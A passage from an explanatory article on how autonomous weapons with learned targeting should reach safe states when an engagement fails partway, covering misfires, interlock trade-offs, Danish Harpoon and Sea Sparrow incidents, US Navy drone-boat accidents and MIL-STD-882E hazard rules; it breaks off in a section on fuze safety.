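# Fail-safe handling of partial failures in autonomous weapons with learned targeting

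## What are the steps of an engagement, and how can one fail partway?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Navies have used such weapons for decades, mostly guns and missiles that defend a ship against incoming fire. Some drones that circle over an area and dive on what they find are also autonomous weapons. In most autonomous weapons, engineers wrote the rules for what counts as a target. Some newer ones use learned targeting, in which a model trained on data detects, classifies or selects the targets.

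An engagement is the whole sequence from selecting a target to the weapon's effect and the check of its result. A partial failure happens when a step fails, or its outcome is unknown, after earlier steps have already changed the state of the weapon. For example, when a missile's motor fails to ignite, the battery is already running, the missile holds target data, and the crew has permission to fire. A person or software must then choose what happens next. The usual goal is a safe state, meaning the condition with the least risk of unintended harm that the weapon can still reach. Often the weapon can no longer return to the condition it was stored in.

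The main American policy on these weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines failure broadly as any "actual or perceived" loss of intended function. The causes it lists include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. Perceived failures matter because a crew that wrongly believes its launcher has failed may act on that belief, and the action can do as much damage as a real fault. The department most wants to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack.

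### One missile in eight steps

Take a generic guided missile on a launcher, with a crew nearby and a target some distance away. Its engagement has eight steps.

| Step | What it changes | Can anyone undo it? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | An object on a sensor gets a label, such as hostile or friendly | Yes, at no cost | The label is wrong, or the identification system drops out |
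| Authorise | A person, directly or through rules set in advance, permits an attack | Yes, before ignition, if the withdrawal reaches the launcher in time | The permission attaches to the wrong object, or outlasts the facts behind it |
| Prepare | The missile receives power and target data | Partly: the crew can clear the data, but a single-use battery cannot be recharged | Power does not come up, the data do not load, or a self-test reports a fault |
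| Ignite | The rocket motor burns | No | The motor does not light, lights late, or burns badly |
| Separate | The missile leaves the launcher | No | The missile sticks, or leaves with damage |
| Arm | The fuze removes the barriers that keep the warhead from detonating | In many designs, no | The warhead stays inert, or becomes live too early |
| Guide | The missile steers towards the target | The course, sometimes; the launch, never | The missile loses the target, follows another object, or loses its link |
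| Assess | The crew forms a belief about the result | The belief, yes; a second shot based on it, no | The crew takes a miss for a hit, a hit for a miss, or sees nothing |

Real weapons merge these steps, skip some or take them in a different order. A gravity bomb has no motor to ignite. Some missiles leave the tube on a burst of gas and ignite their motors in the air, and some find their target only in flight. The eight-step missile example is deliberately simple, but the pattern in the table's third column holds fairly widely.

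The identify and authorise steps change only records and permissions, so a crew can reverse them with an order. The prepare step is harder to reverse because it involves chemistry as well as data. Many missiles run on a battery that works only once, and after starting it the crew must either fire the missile fairly soon or send it back for refurbishment. After ignition, nobody can restore the missile to the launcher as it was, and what remains to be settled is where it goes and whether its warhead is live when it gets there. The safe state therefore changes during the engagement. Before preparation it is an inactive missile in its launcher, but a minute later it may be an unarmed missile falling into empty sea.

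The barriers in the fuze are an example of an interlock, a device or rule that blocks a step until stated conditions are met. Here the main condition is that the missile has been launched and has travelled clear of its crew. This interlock protects people near the launcher but does not guard against a wrong label. A hardware fault tends to stop the chain of steps, but if the crew or the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber at the identify step, every later step can work perfectly and the result is still an unintended engagement.

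### Done, not done, unknown

Most steps begin with a command from a person or a computer. Either the weapon carried out the command, it did not, or nobody can tell whether it did. A step counts as "done" if it took place, whether or not it was a good idea.

When the crew presses the firing button and nothing visible happens, the command may not have reached the missile, the igniter may be dead, or the igniter may have worked and left the propellant smouldering, with the motor about to light in a few seconds or minutes. Crews call it a misfire if the weapon does not fire on command, and a hangfire if it fires after an unintended delay. The crew cannot at first tell a hangfire from a misfire. Walking up to the launcher to replace the round is reasonable if the circuit is dead but could be fatal if the motor is about to light.

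If a step is clearly done, the engagement goes on to the next one. If it is definitely not done, the crew can stop or consider a retry, which is a second attempt at the failed step against the same intended target, by the same weapon or another. Either choice can be hard, but the crew knows what state the engagement is in. When the outcome is unknown, any option may rest on a wrong assumption about what happened. A retry may send two missiles where the commander wanted one, and the second may arrive after the target has gone and find something else. Holding back may leave a ship undefended against a missile that is still coming.

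People often assume that a launch failed because no report of it arrived, which is a mistake. Suppose a remote launcher, out of its crew's sight, reports each launch over a radio link. In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 launch commands fail, and the link loses 1% of the reports from the 980 that succeed. The crew will receive no report about 30 times, 20 because the missile did not launch and about 10 because the report was lost. The missile has therefore launched in about a third of the cases where the crew receives no report.

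If the launcher improves so that only 5 commands in 1,000 fail, and the link stays the same, the crew hears nothing about 15 times in 1,000. In 10 of those cases, the missile is already in the air. Improving the launcher therefore makes silence more likely to mean that the missile launched. A crew that learned on the older equipment to treat silence as a failed launch would now be wrong about two times in three.

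Payment systems face the same problem when a shop sends a charge to a bank and the connection drops before the reply. The standard remedy is to design the request so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Some weapon commands already work this way, such as clearing a missile's target data. Launching does not, at least when the second command goes to a second missile, and no software can change that after the fact.

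Adding sensors, such as a switch that registers the missile leaving its rail, turns many unknown outcomes into known ones. But the switch can also stick, which leaves the crew with two conflicting reports. Waiting helps too, because a hangfire eventually either fires or becomes very unlikely to fire. How long the crew can wait depends on the incoming threats.

The same uncertainty occurs in the rest of the chain. An operator who sends an abort to a missile in flight may not learn whether the missile received it. A missile that lands without exploding may still be armed, which could endanger whoever finds it. The final step, assess, often ends in "unknown" because smoke, distance or a broken camera prevents a clear view of the target.

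### Stopping safely and carrying on safely

Engineers generally handle faults in one of two ways. A fail-safe system is designed to move to a safe state when a fault occurs. The textbook example is a traditional railway signal, which goes to "stop" when it loses its control current, because a stopped train is fairly safe. A fail-operational system is designed to be able to continue its task after a fault. Airliner flight controls have to work this way because an aircraft at cruising height has no comparable safe state.

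Before ignition, the eight-step missile can stop, like the train, and stopping is usually right as far as the missile itself is concerned. After separation, it is like the aircraft and can no longer stop. The only choice left is where it comes down, and that requires working guidance. Shutting down the steering at the first sign of a fault would therefore hardly be safe, because nothing would control where the missile landed.

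A second complication is that the safety of holding fire depends on what the target is. Holding fire protects an unidentified contact that turns out to be a friendly aircraft, but gets people on the ship killed if the contact is an incoming missile. The Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off in its definition of failure, under which minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and expressly does not mean never firing. Any description of a weapon as "fail-safe" therefore needs to specify whom it is safe for and from which step of the engagement.

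### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense defines autonomy in weapons by who selects the target, regardless of the hardware. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

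The policy's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A "fire and forget" missile that steers itself to its target therefore counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose the target.

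Semi-autonomous and autonomous versions of the eight-step missile differ mainly at the identify and authorise steps. The semi-autonomous version does not proceed until an operator selects a particular vehicle. With the autonomous version, the operator gives permission by switching the weapon on, perhaps before any target is in range, and the weapon's software selects the target later. From the prepare step onwards the hardware can be identical, and an igniter can fail in the same way in both versions. The operator of the semi-autonomous version is more likely to notice the failure, because someone who has just selected a target is watching for a launch, while someone who activated a weapon an hour ago may not know that an engagement has begun.

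A partial failure can also make a semi-autonomous weapon act like an autonomous one. Some semi-autonomous missiles lock on to their target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures meant to ensure that, when the seeker switches on, only the selected targets are in its view. If a launch comes late, other vehicles may have driven into view, and the missile may home on one that no operator chose, even though its design has not changed.

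Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a similar case with no mechanical fault. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Under the policy, a particular formation counts as a specific target group, while a general class such as "tanks of this model" does not. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the scattered tanks one by one. In terms of the eight steps, the authorise step succeeded, but the authorisation later became outdated.

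Nor does a weapon always stay in one category. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit several of the definitions depending on the mode in which they operate, and gives as its example C-RAM, a defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but according to Just Security, which cites a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final call on each attack. (The definitions themselves may move. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the policy within 90 days, and argues that software which directs other weapons should count as a weapon system too.)

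### Written criteria and learned ones

How a weapon recognises a target is a separate question from who selects it. In fixed-function guidance, engineers write the target criteria, and none come from training data. The rule in a simple heat seeker, for example, amounts to "steer towards the strongest heat source in view, if it is above this level". This rule is crude, and early heat seekers sometimes steered towards the sun, but an engineer investigating such a miss can show how the sun satisfied the rule.

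A trained image classifier learns to recognise objects from examples instead of following a written rule. Its developers collect many thousands of pictures labelled "tank", "truck", "tractor" and so on, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. Given a new picture, the model returns a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.93". If the object was a tractor, developers can't trace the error to a written criterion, only to a very large set of numbers that gave the right answer on most of the training pictures. The errors of such models follow patterns of their own, which makes them harder to bound in advance than the heat seeker's.

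Many autonomous weapons use no machine learning. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that ships carry against incoming missiles, entered service around 1980, and *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses it to illustrate autonomy in short-range air defence. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes automated air defences as completing engagements without human intervention, but only in a narrow range of conditions and against parameters that a person set in advance. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, likewise describes most of the older sensor-triggered weapons as defensive, with fixed "target profiles". The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that attacks radar transmitters, is an offensive example that Just Security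 considers arguably autonomous under the American definition.

The reverse combination also exists. According to Just Security, drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 used onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, while operators still chose the final target groups on their screens.

Evidence for fully autonomous weapons with learned targeting is thinner and more contested. Just Security relays reports that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements conflict, so the safest reading is that public evidence does not establish how autonomous the V2U is.

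Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s, while machine learning in weapons was still experimental in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), a summary of the SIPRI survey. Most of the operating record of autonomous weapons, including accidents, therefore comes from machines whose targeting criteria were written rather than learned. The eight-step missile can carry either kind of seeker. Replacing its heat seeker with an image classifier changes how the missile identifies its target and guides itself toward it, but leaves the battery, motor, launcher and fuze unchanged.

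## What should a weapon do when a step fails partway?

The safe state of the eight-step missile changes from step to step, and reaching it usually has a downside for someone. The table below gives the best available response to a failure at each step and the harm that response can cause. It is a reasoned sketch, not drawn from any published standard, so a designer would have to redo it for each real weapon.

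| Step that fails | Best available response | Harm the response can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Stay inert: treat the object as unidentified and prepare nothing | A real attacker gets closer, or gets through |
| Authorise | Stay inert: let the permission lapse and ask for a new one | The crew loses time, and perhaps its only chance to fire |
| Prepare | Return to inert: remove power, clear the target data, let the battery run down | The ship has one missile fewer until a depot refurbishes the round |
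| Ignite | Hold and isolate: keep the launcher pointed at clear space, keep people away, and wait | The launcher is out of use, and traffic in front of it has to stop |
| Separate | If the missile is stuck, hold and isolate; if it has left with damage, land unarmed in an empty area | A burning motor can set fire to the launcher, and a damaged missile may fall short of the empty area |
| Arm | Land unarmed | An unexploded warhead lies where somebody may find it |
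| Guide | Divert to an empty area, or self-destruct | The area may not be empty, and fragments fall on whatever is below |
| Assess | Hold further shots until a second source confirms the result | A target that survived has time to attack or escape |

In the first three rows, the main drawback is a lost opportunity to fire. That can be serious on a ship under attack, but nothing dangerous has left the launcher. From ignition onwards, the response mostly shifts the danger from one group of people to another. For example, diverting a missile away from a town and into the sea could endanger people on a fishing boat.

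Every response also depends on certain parts working, and those may be the parts that failed. A missile with failed guidance cannot divert. If its warhead never armed, it also cannot use that warhead to destroy itself, so it can only land unarmed. A launcher that does not respond to its "off" command cannot return the missile to an inert state. Each row therefore needs a fallback response, preferably one that depends on fewer working parts than the first.

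The crew may also not know which row applies, because at first it cannot tell a dead firing circuit from a hangfire. People near the launcher should therefore act as though the weapon has reached the more dangerous step until a check rules that out. This rule protects them, but it can be disruptive, as an incident on a Danish frigate showed in 2024.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons engineers call the conflict between working on demand and staying safe "always/never". *Sandia's unique role in nuclear deterrence*, from the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, describes the principle that a weapon always works as intended when authorised and never works under any other circumstances. Sandia's documentary about the principle, *Always/Never* (Curry, 2010), covers the crashes of bombers carrying nuclear weapons at Goldsboro in North Carolina, Palomares in Spain and Thule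 in Greenland.

Engineers treat reliability and safety differently. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines reliability as the probability that a weapon performs as designed, and calls for high reliability in the conditions expected in wartime. Safety has to hold in those conditions and also in a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike, whether or not anyone is there to intervene. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident.

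To meet such limits, designers rely mostly on passive measures, which need no power, software or human attention during an accident. One is a lock that opens only on a unique signal and jams in the safe position if it receives anything else. Another is a component that the weapon needs in order to work but that fails early in extreme conditions such as a fire. Both measures strengthen "never" but somewhat weaken "always", because the lock also jams if a genuine signal arrives corrupted, and the component can fail too early.

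The Department of Defense acknowledges that designers weigh safety features against performance, and that not every warhead has every available feature. For example, the least sensitive explosives are heavier and bulkier than ordinary ones, so some designs don't use them. Every American warhead must still meet the numerical limits.

Suppose a weapon has *n* interlocks in a row, all of which must open before it can fire. Each has a probability *q* of blocking a genuine order and *p* of opening when it should not. If the interlocks fail independently, the weapon fails to fire when needed with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and all the interlocks open wrongly with probability *p*ⁿ. The next table shows this trade-off using an invented value of 1 in 100 for both *p* and *q*.

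| Arrangement | Blocks a genuine order | Opens when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two locks, both must open | About 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three locks, all must open | About 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three locks, any two must open | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

Adding a second and a third lock makes a wrongful firing far less likely, but triples the chance that the weapon will not fire when its crew needs it. That seems a good tradeoff for most weapons, but it gets worse with each lock. Once the chance of a wrongful firing is down to one in a million, a fourth lock removes very little risk and still blocks one more genuine order in every hundred.

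The design in the last row of the table partly solves this problem. If the weapon needs any two of three locks to open, one faulty lock can neither fire it nor stop it, and both kinds of error are rarer than with a single lock. However, this design needs extra hardware and protects much less well against unintended firing than one that needs all three locks to open.

All of these figures assume independence, and that assumption is often wrong. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as a shared power supply or a shared line of software, defeats several attempts or safeguards at once. If one wrongful opening in ten comes from a cause that all three locks share, all three will open wrongly about 1 time in 1,000, a thousand times the table's figure. American nuclear weapons therefore typically use two different locks with different patterns, so that a flaw in one is less likely to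 exist in the other. In the eight-step missile, three interlocks that all open on the label "hostile" offer little more protection than one, because a single wrong label opens all three.

Nuclear weapons are in storage nearly all the time, and a wrongful detonation would be a catastrophe, so it makes sense to lean heavily towards "never". A ship's air defences are different. In early 2024 the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt was protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea when Houthi drones attacked, and for about half an hour it could not fire its Evolved Sea Sparrow air defence missiles. Denmark's Defence Command, in a document published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, rated the risk to the ship as limited because it could still use its primary weapon against drones. If that means the ship's 76 mm guns, the assessment was optimistic, because up to half of their rounds reportedly exploded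 too early and close to the ship, according to The War Zone's *Harpoon Missile Malfunction On Danish Frigate Closes Part Of Baltic Strait*. The frigate still shot down four drones, and other vessels dealt with the rest.

Whatever caused the missile fault, it was a failure of "always", the requirement that a weapon work whenever it is properly ordered to. An engineer who thinks only about "never", the requirement that it not fire otherwise, might call a ship safe when it cannot launch its missiles, even though this could put its crew in danger.

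### A booster that would not switch off

About a month later, the opposite problem occurred on another frigate of the same class. On 4 April 2024, the Niels Juel was in port at Korsør, Denmark, with live Harpoon anti-ship missiles aboard. A Harpoon has two engines. A solid-fuel booster launches it clear of the ship and drops away, then a turbojet carries it to a target that can be 75 nautical miles away.

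According to the military's first statement, the crew activated one missile's booster during a mandatory test and could not deactivate it. The test involved only the booster, so the military ruled out the warhead exploding or the turbojet starting, but not a launch. On its booster alone, the missile could have flown several kilometres and come down on whatever was there.

The crew had tried to return the missile to an inert state and had apparently failed, so the remaining option from the first table was "hold and isolate". The military declared a danger area that extended 5 to 7 kilometres southwest of the base and up to about 1,000 metres above the water. It informed the police and the Danish Maritime Authority, closed the airspace and asked approaching ships to wait. DW's *Denmark* (2024) reported that the maritime authority warned of "falling missile fragments".

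The danger area covered part of the Great Belt, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes and a main route into the Baltic. The bridge across the strait lay outside the area, so cars and trains kept running. The Local, a news site, reported that the sea lane and airspace were closed from mid-afternoon to 8 p.m.

Specialists from the defence ministry's procurement agency spent the afternoon trying to determine whether the booster was really armed, as the first statement had said, or whether the launcher was showing an electronic error message. After several tests, the Defence Command announced that the booster was not armed and that the missile could not launch. The Maritime Executive's *Busy Shipping Lane off Denmark Closed Due to Malfunctioning Harpoon Missile* (2024) reported the announcement the same evening. Seawaves' *Situation with missile solved* gives the same finding in a rough English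 version of the announcement, but it dates the fault to 30 March, while the other accounts date it to 4 April.

(It is easy to confuse two statements here. The early reports that the missile was "not armed" referred to the warhead. The evening announcement was about the booster, and only the booster could have launched the missile.)

The later finding that the booster was not armed is fairly solid, because the Defence Command itself announced it after testing the actual missile. The explanation is a little less certain. Maritimedanmark.dk's *Skibstrafikken i Storebælt frigivet på ny*, an article in the Danish shipping press, states flatly that the booster had never been activated and that the cause was an electronic error message. The military's announcement implies as much, since it named only two possibilities and excluded one, but a report on Nordot the next day still listed both.

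If the finding is right, no missile was ever about to launch. The crew did not know the weapon's state, and for several hours nobody could tell whether it was dangerous. In the Department of Defense's terms, that would be a "perceived" failure.

The closure was the right response given what the crew knew. At the time, their only evidence about the booster was an indication that it was active. If that indication had been correct, people on ships passing in front of the launcher could have been killed, whereas the closure kept some ships at anchor for a few hours.

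The crew could have learned the booster's state sooner. The ship appears to have had no second, independent way to check it, so the crew had to wait for specialists and their test equipment. A separate indicator that the crew could read from a safe place might have cut the closure from hours to minutes. It would need its own circuit, because a fault in a shared circuit could make both indicators show the same wrong state.

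### Drone boats that stopped

In the US Navy's 2025 drone-boat tests, some vessels went into what looks like a textbook safe state, and that state became the hazard. The tests covered the boats and their control software and did not involve firing weapons.

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that in the first incident, in May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They were running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The idle boats became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and personnel worked through the night to tow them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m. It is not entirely clear how many stopped. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* gives the number as more than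 a dozen.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors complained of safety violations and misleading guidance from Anduril in a follow-up report that the newspaper saw. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration immediately.

Anduril replied in a blog post that it does fail "a lot" and that the failures in the press were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. It said the stories were snapshots without context and had clearly come from competitors. DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025) reported that the company listed Lattice among the products that had failed in testing and called such failures an unavoidable part of development. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* reported that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, wrote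 that the company would not slow down.

Anduril has a point about testing, which exists to find faults before they matter. But the number of other tests that went well is little evidence that idling was the right response in this one. It was probably right for a single boat in open water, because a boat that no longer accepts orders should not keep driving, and idling is about the simplest way to stop. But when a whole group idles at once, near other ships and into the night, the boats become drifting obstacles. They were running the same software, so there was no good reason to expect them to fail one at a time, and a designer who had considered each boat separately would have missed the problem.

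In July, a drone boat stopped unexpectedly off California and became an obstacle to another. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. Reuters broke the story, which Station HYPO's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) reprints in full. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.

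In another accident a few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support vessel towing it, throwing the vessel's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The Navy called on the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol for help and ended the test early, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, which does not make the original source clear, adds that the drones were being towed with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, and that the plan was to enable the software only well out to sea. If that account is right, the tow crew was relying on the drone to stay inert, and it did not.

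One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. No public investigation seems to have confirmed this. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, as TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* also reported. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris would not discuss the contract, but an executive said the company stands behind the safety and integrity of its product.

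Such a collision can be expected when one vehicle's safe state depends on another's behaviour. The stalled boat was safe only if everything around it kept clear, which required the second boat, or whoever was supervising it, to know that the first had stopped. It is not public whether that information was passed on or whether the second boat could have acted on it.

The same types of boat have since been armed. In July 2026, American forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas, and BlackSea's boats took part in their first live-fire exercise, according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Idling would be a considerably worse response for a boat carrying a warhead, because the vessel sent to tow it home would be approaching a weapon in an unknown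 state, as the Danish specialists were, but this weapon would also be adrift.

### What the designer has to write down

A designer therefore has to specify a safe state for every step of the engagement, because one general instruction such as "on any fault, shut down" will be wrong for some of them. The designer should also list the parts that each safe state needs and specify what the weapon does if one of them has failed. For the Niels Juel's booster, the specification might have read: "Deactivate. If the launcher still indicates an active booster, treat the missile as able to launch, clear the area ahead of it, and check the booster by separate means." The Danes did almost exactly this, although the means for the separate check had to be brought to the ship.

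Weapons that operate in groups also need entries for the group as a whole. Thirty boats might idle one by one if they are far apart, but move to separate waiting points if they are close together and can still steer. Before the test begins, the plan has to include enough vessels to tow the boats if they can't steer, and somewhere to tow them.

The specification must also set out who is told of the fault, how quickly, and by whom. The operator should be told, but the people in danger are often others, such as ships' masters in the Great Belt who had nothing to do with the Danish navy, or the crew of a tug. By a long-standing convention at sea, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, so that strangers know to keep clear without having to speak to anyone aboard.

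A drone boat can carry the same lights, but the fault that stops the boat may also stop the warning. A common remedy is for each boat to transmit a short "still working" signal every second or so, and for its neighbours to steer clear if the signal stops. Silence is a good enough reason to steer clear, because avoiding a healthy boat does little harm, but it would be a bad reason to send a second missile.

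The messages "the booster is active" and "the launcher indicates that the booster is active" call for the same danger area, but with the second, specialists know to test the indicator as well as the missile. Someone must also have the authority to declare the weapon safe again, or a precaution may last much longer than the fault. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) leaves the emergency response to damaged weapons to separate directives. Such an arrangement works only if everyone knows who decides that a weapon counts as damaged, and when.

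Finally, the report has to reach senior officials. Denmark's defence minister did not learn of the Iver Huitfeldt's trouble in the Red Sea for nearly a month, and he dismissed the chief of defence over it on 3 April 2024, the day before the Niels Juel's test. Other ships of the class carried similar equipment, but nobody outside the Iver Huitfeldt's chain of command could check them for the same fault until someone reported it.

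## What do existing weapon safety standards require?

The United States has a general standard for finding and ranking hazards, and narrower ones for fuzes, rocket motor ignition and software. NATO has counterparts for most of the narrower ones. These rules mainly protect people from weapons that go off at the wrong time or in the wrong place, and give much less protection against weapons that work properly but hit the wrong target.

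### Ranking the hazards

The general standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which the department amended slightly in 2023. It deals with mishaps, meaning events that unintentionally cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. This includes shooting down the wrong aircraft but not sinking an intended target.

Engineers assign each hazard a risk level by rating how severe the resulting mishap could be and how likely it is. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, cause irreversible and significant environmental harm, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps involve at least one lost working day or at least $100,000 in losses, and negligible ones involve less.

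| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training or protective equipment can earn it.

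Suppose the eight-step missile's motor could light while a sailor is working in front of the launcher. The sailor could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If the engineers judge the accident unlikely but possible during the launcher's life, its probability is "remote" and the risk is Serious. Before the weapon exposes anyone to that risk, an official with the right authority has to accept it and a representative of the weapon's users has to agree. A redesign that makes the accident "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, lowers the risk to Medium, the lowest it can go unless the hazard is eliminated.

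The highest category on the severity scale covers any accident that kills one or more people. Unless a programme gets approval for its own scale, a targeting error that leads a weapon to shoot down an airliner with 200 people aboard gets the same severity rating as a motor accident that kills one sailor.

Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in their master's thesis *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, criticized traditional risk assessment for focusing on component failures instead of the hazards present before anything fails. That seems a fair criticism of how engineers often use such tables, but it is less fair to the standard itself, which also requires them to examine human interfaces, the intended use and the operating environment. The criticism still matters for targeting, because an operator and a classifier can both select the same wrong target without any component having failed.

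### Removing a hazard comes before warning about it

Once engineers have ranked a hazard, they must reduce it in a fixed order of preference, starting with the most effective measures. One such hazard is that a hangfire could burn a crew member who has walked up to inspect the missile. The examples below do not come from the standard.

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design. A missile that leaves its tube on a burst of gas and lights its motor in the air is much less likely to burn anyone at the launcher.
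2. Change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe, for example by having machinery unload the launcher.
3. Add a device that interrupts the accident, such as a lock that keeps the access door shut until the waiting time is over.
4. Add a warning, such as a light showing that the missile received a firing command.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Here, that means teaching the crew to wait.

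Programmes should avoid relying on the fifth level alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. The lower levels depend more on a person noticing something and responding correctly, perhaps at night and under attack. On the Niels Juel, the crew had an indicator (fourth level) and a procedure for clearing the area (fifth level). The indicator was apparently wrong, so safety depended entirely on the procedure.

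Removing one hazard can create another. For example, if a gas-launched missile's motor fails to ignite, the missile falls back and may hit the ship. Engineers therefore have to rank the hazards again after each change.

### How much checking software gets

Engineers can often estimate a switch's failure rate from the records of similar switches. The Department of Defense considers this unworkable for a single software function, because most software is specific to one application and has no comparable history. For software, MIL-STD-882E therefore replaces probability with the degree of control over the hardware.

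Take the function in the eight-step missile's launcher that sends the ignition command. Classifying it takes four steps:

1. Engineers determine what could happen if the software sent the command at the wrong moment. Somebody in front of the launcher could die, so the severity is catastrophic.
2. They determine what could stop a wrong command. Suppose that in this version the computer fires within seconds of finding a target, and nothing else can catch a mistake in time. The function then belongs to control category 1.
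3. They look up the combination in the standard's matrix. Catastrophic severity and category 1 give a criticality index of 1, the most demanding.
4. The index determines the work. For index 1, the programme has to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and also carry out in-depth safety testing.

If the programme skips this work or leaves it unfinished, it must record the function as a High contribution to risk. The manager then has to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

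The next table shows how the result changes with the launcher's design. The severity is catastrophic in the first four rows.

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Sends the ignition command, and nothing can catch a mistake in time | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Sends the command, but an independent mechanism has time to block it | 1 | The same |
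| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that a separate controller has to complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | The same, without the code |
| 4, influential | Informs the operator's decisions, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing | 3 | Requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5, no safety impact | Counts spare missiles for stocktaking | 5 | None |

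In the category names, "autonomous" describes a software function, not the whole weapon. A semi-autonomous missile, whose target a person selected, can still contain category 1 software that steers it.

A programme that moves from category 2 to category 3 no longer has to analyse the code, so it has a reason to argue that a person completes the command. That argument is only as good as the person's chance of noticing a mistake. An operator who sees only the label "hostile" and has four seconds to press a button adds very little protection. Category 3 also calls for redundant, independent safeguards, so a confirmation button alone should not qualify.

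### Fuzes and motors

Fuze designers have worked with stricter rules for much longer. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a conference presentation, most of these rules exist because soldiers and civilians died. Fuzes from the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. The requirement for two independent physical conditions began with the fuzes of the Second World War.

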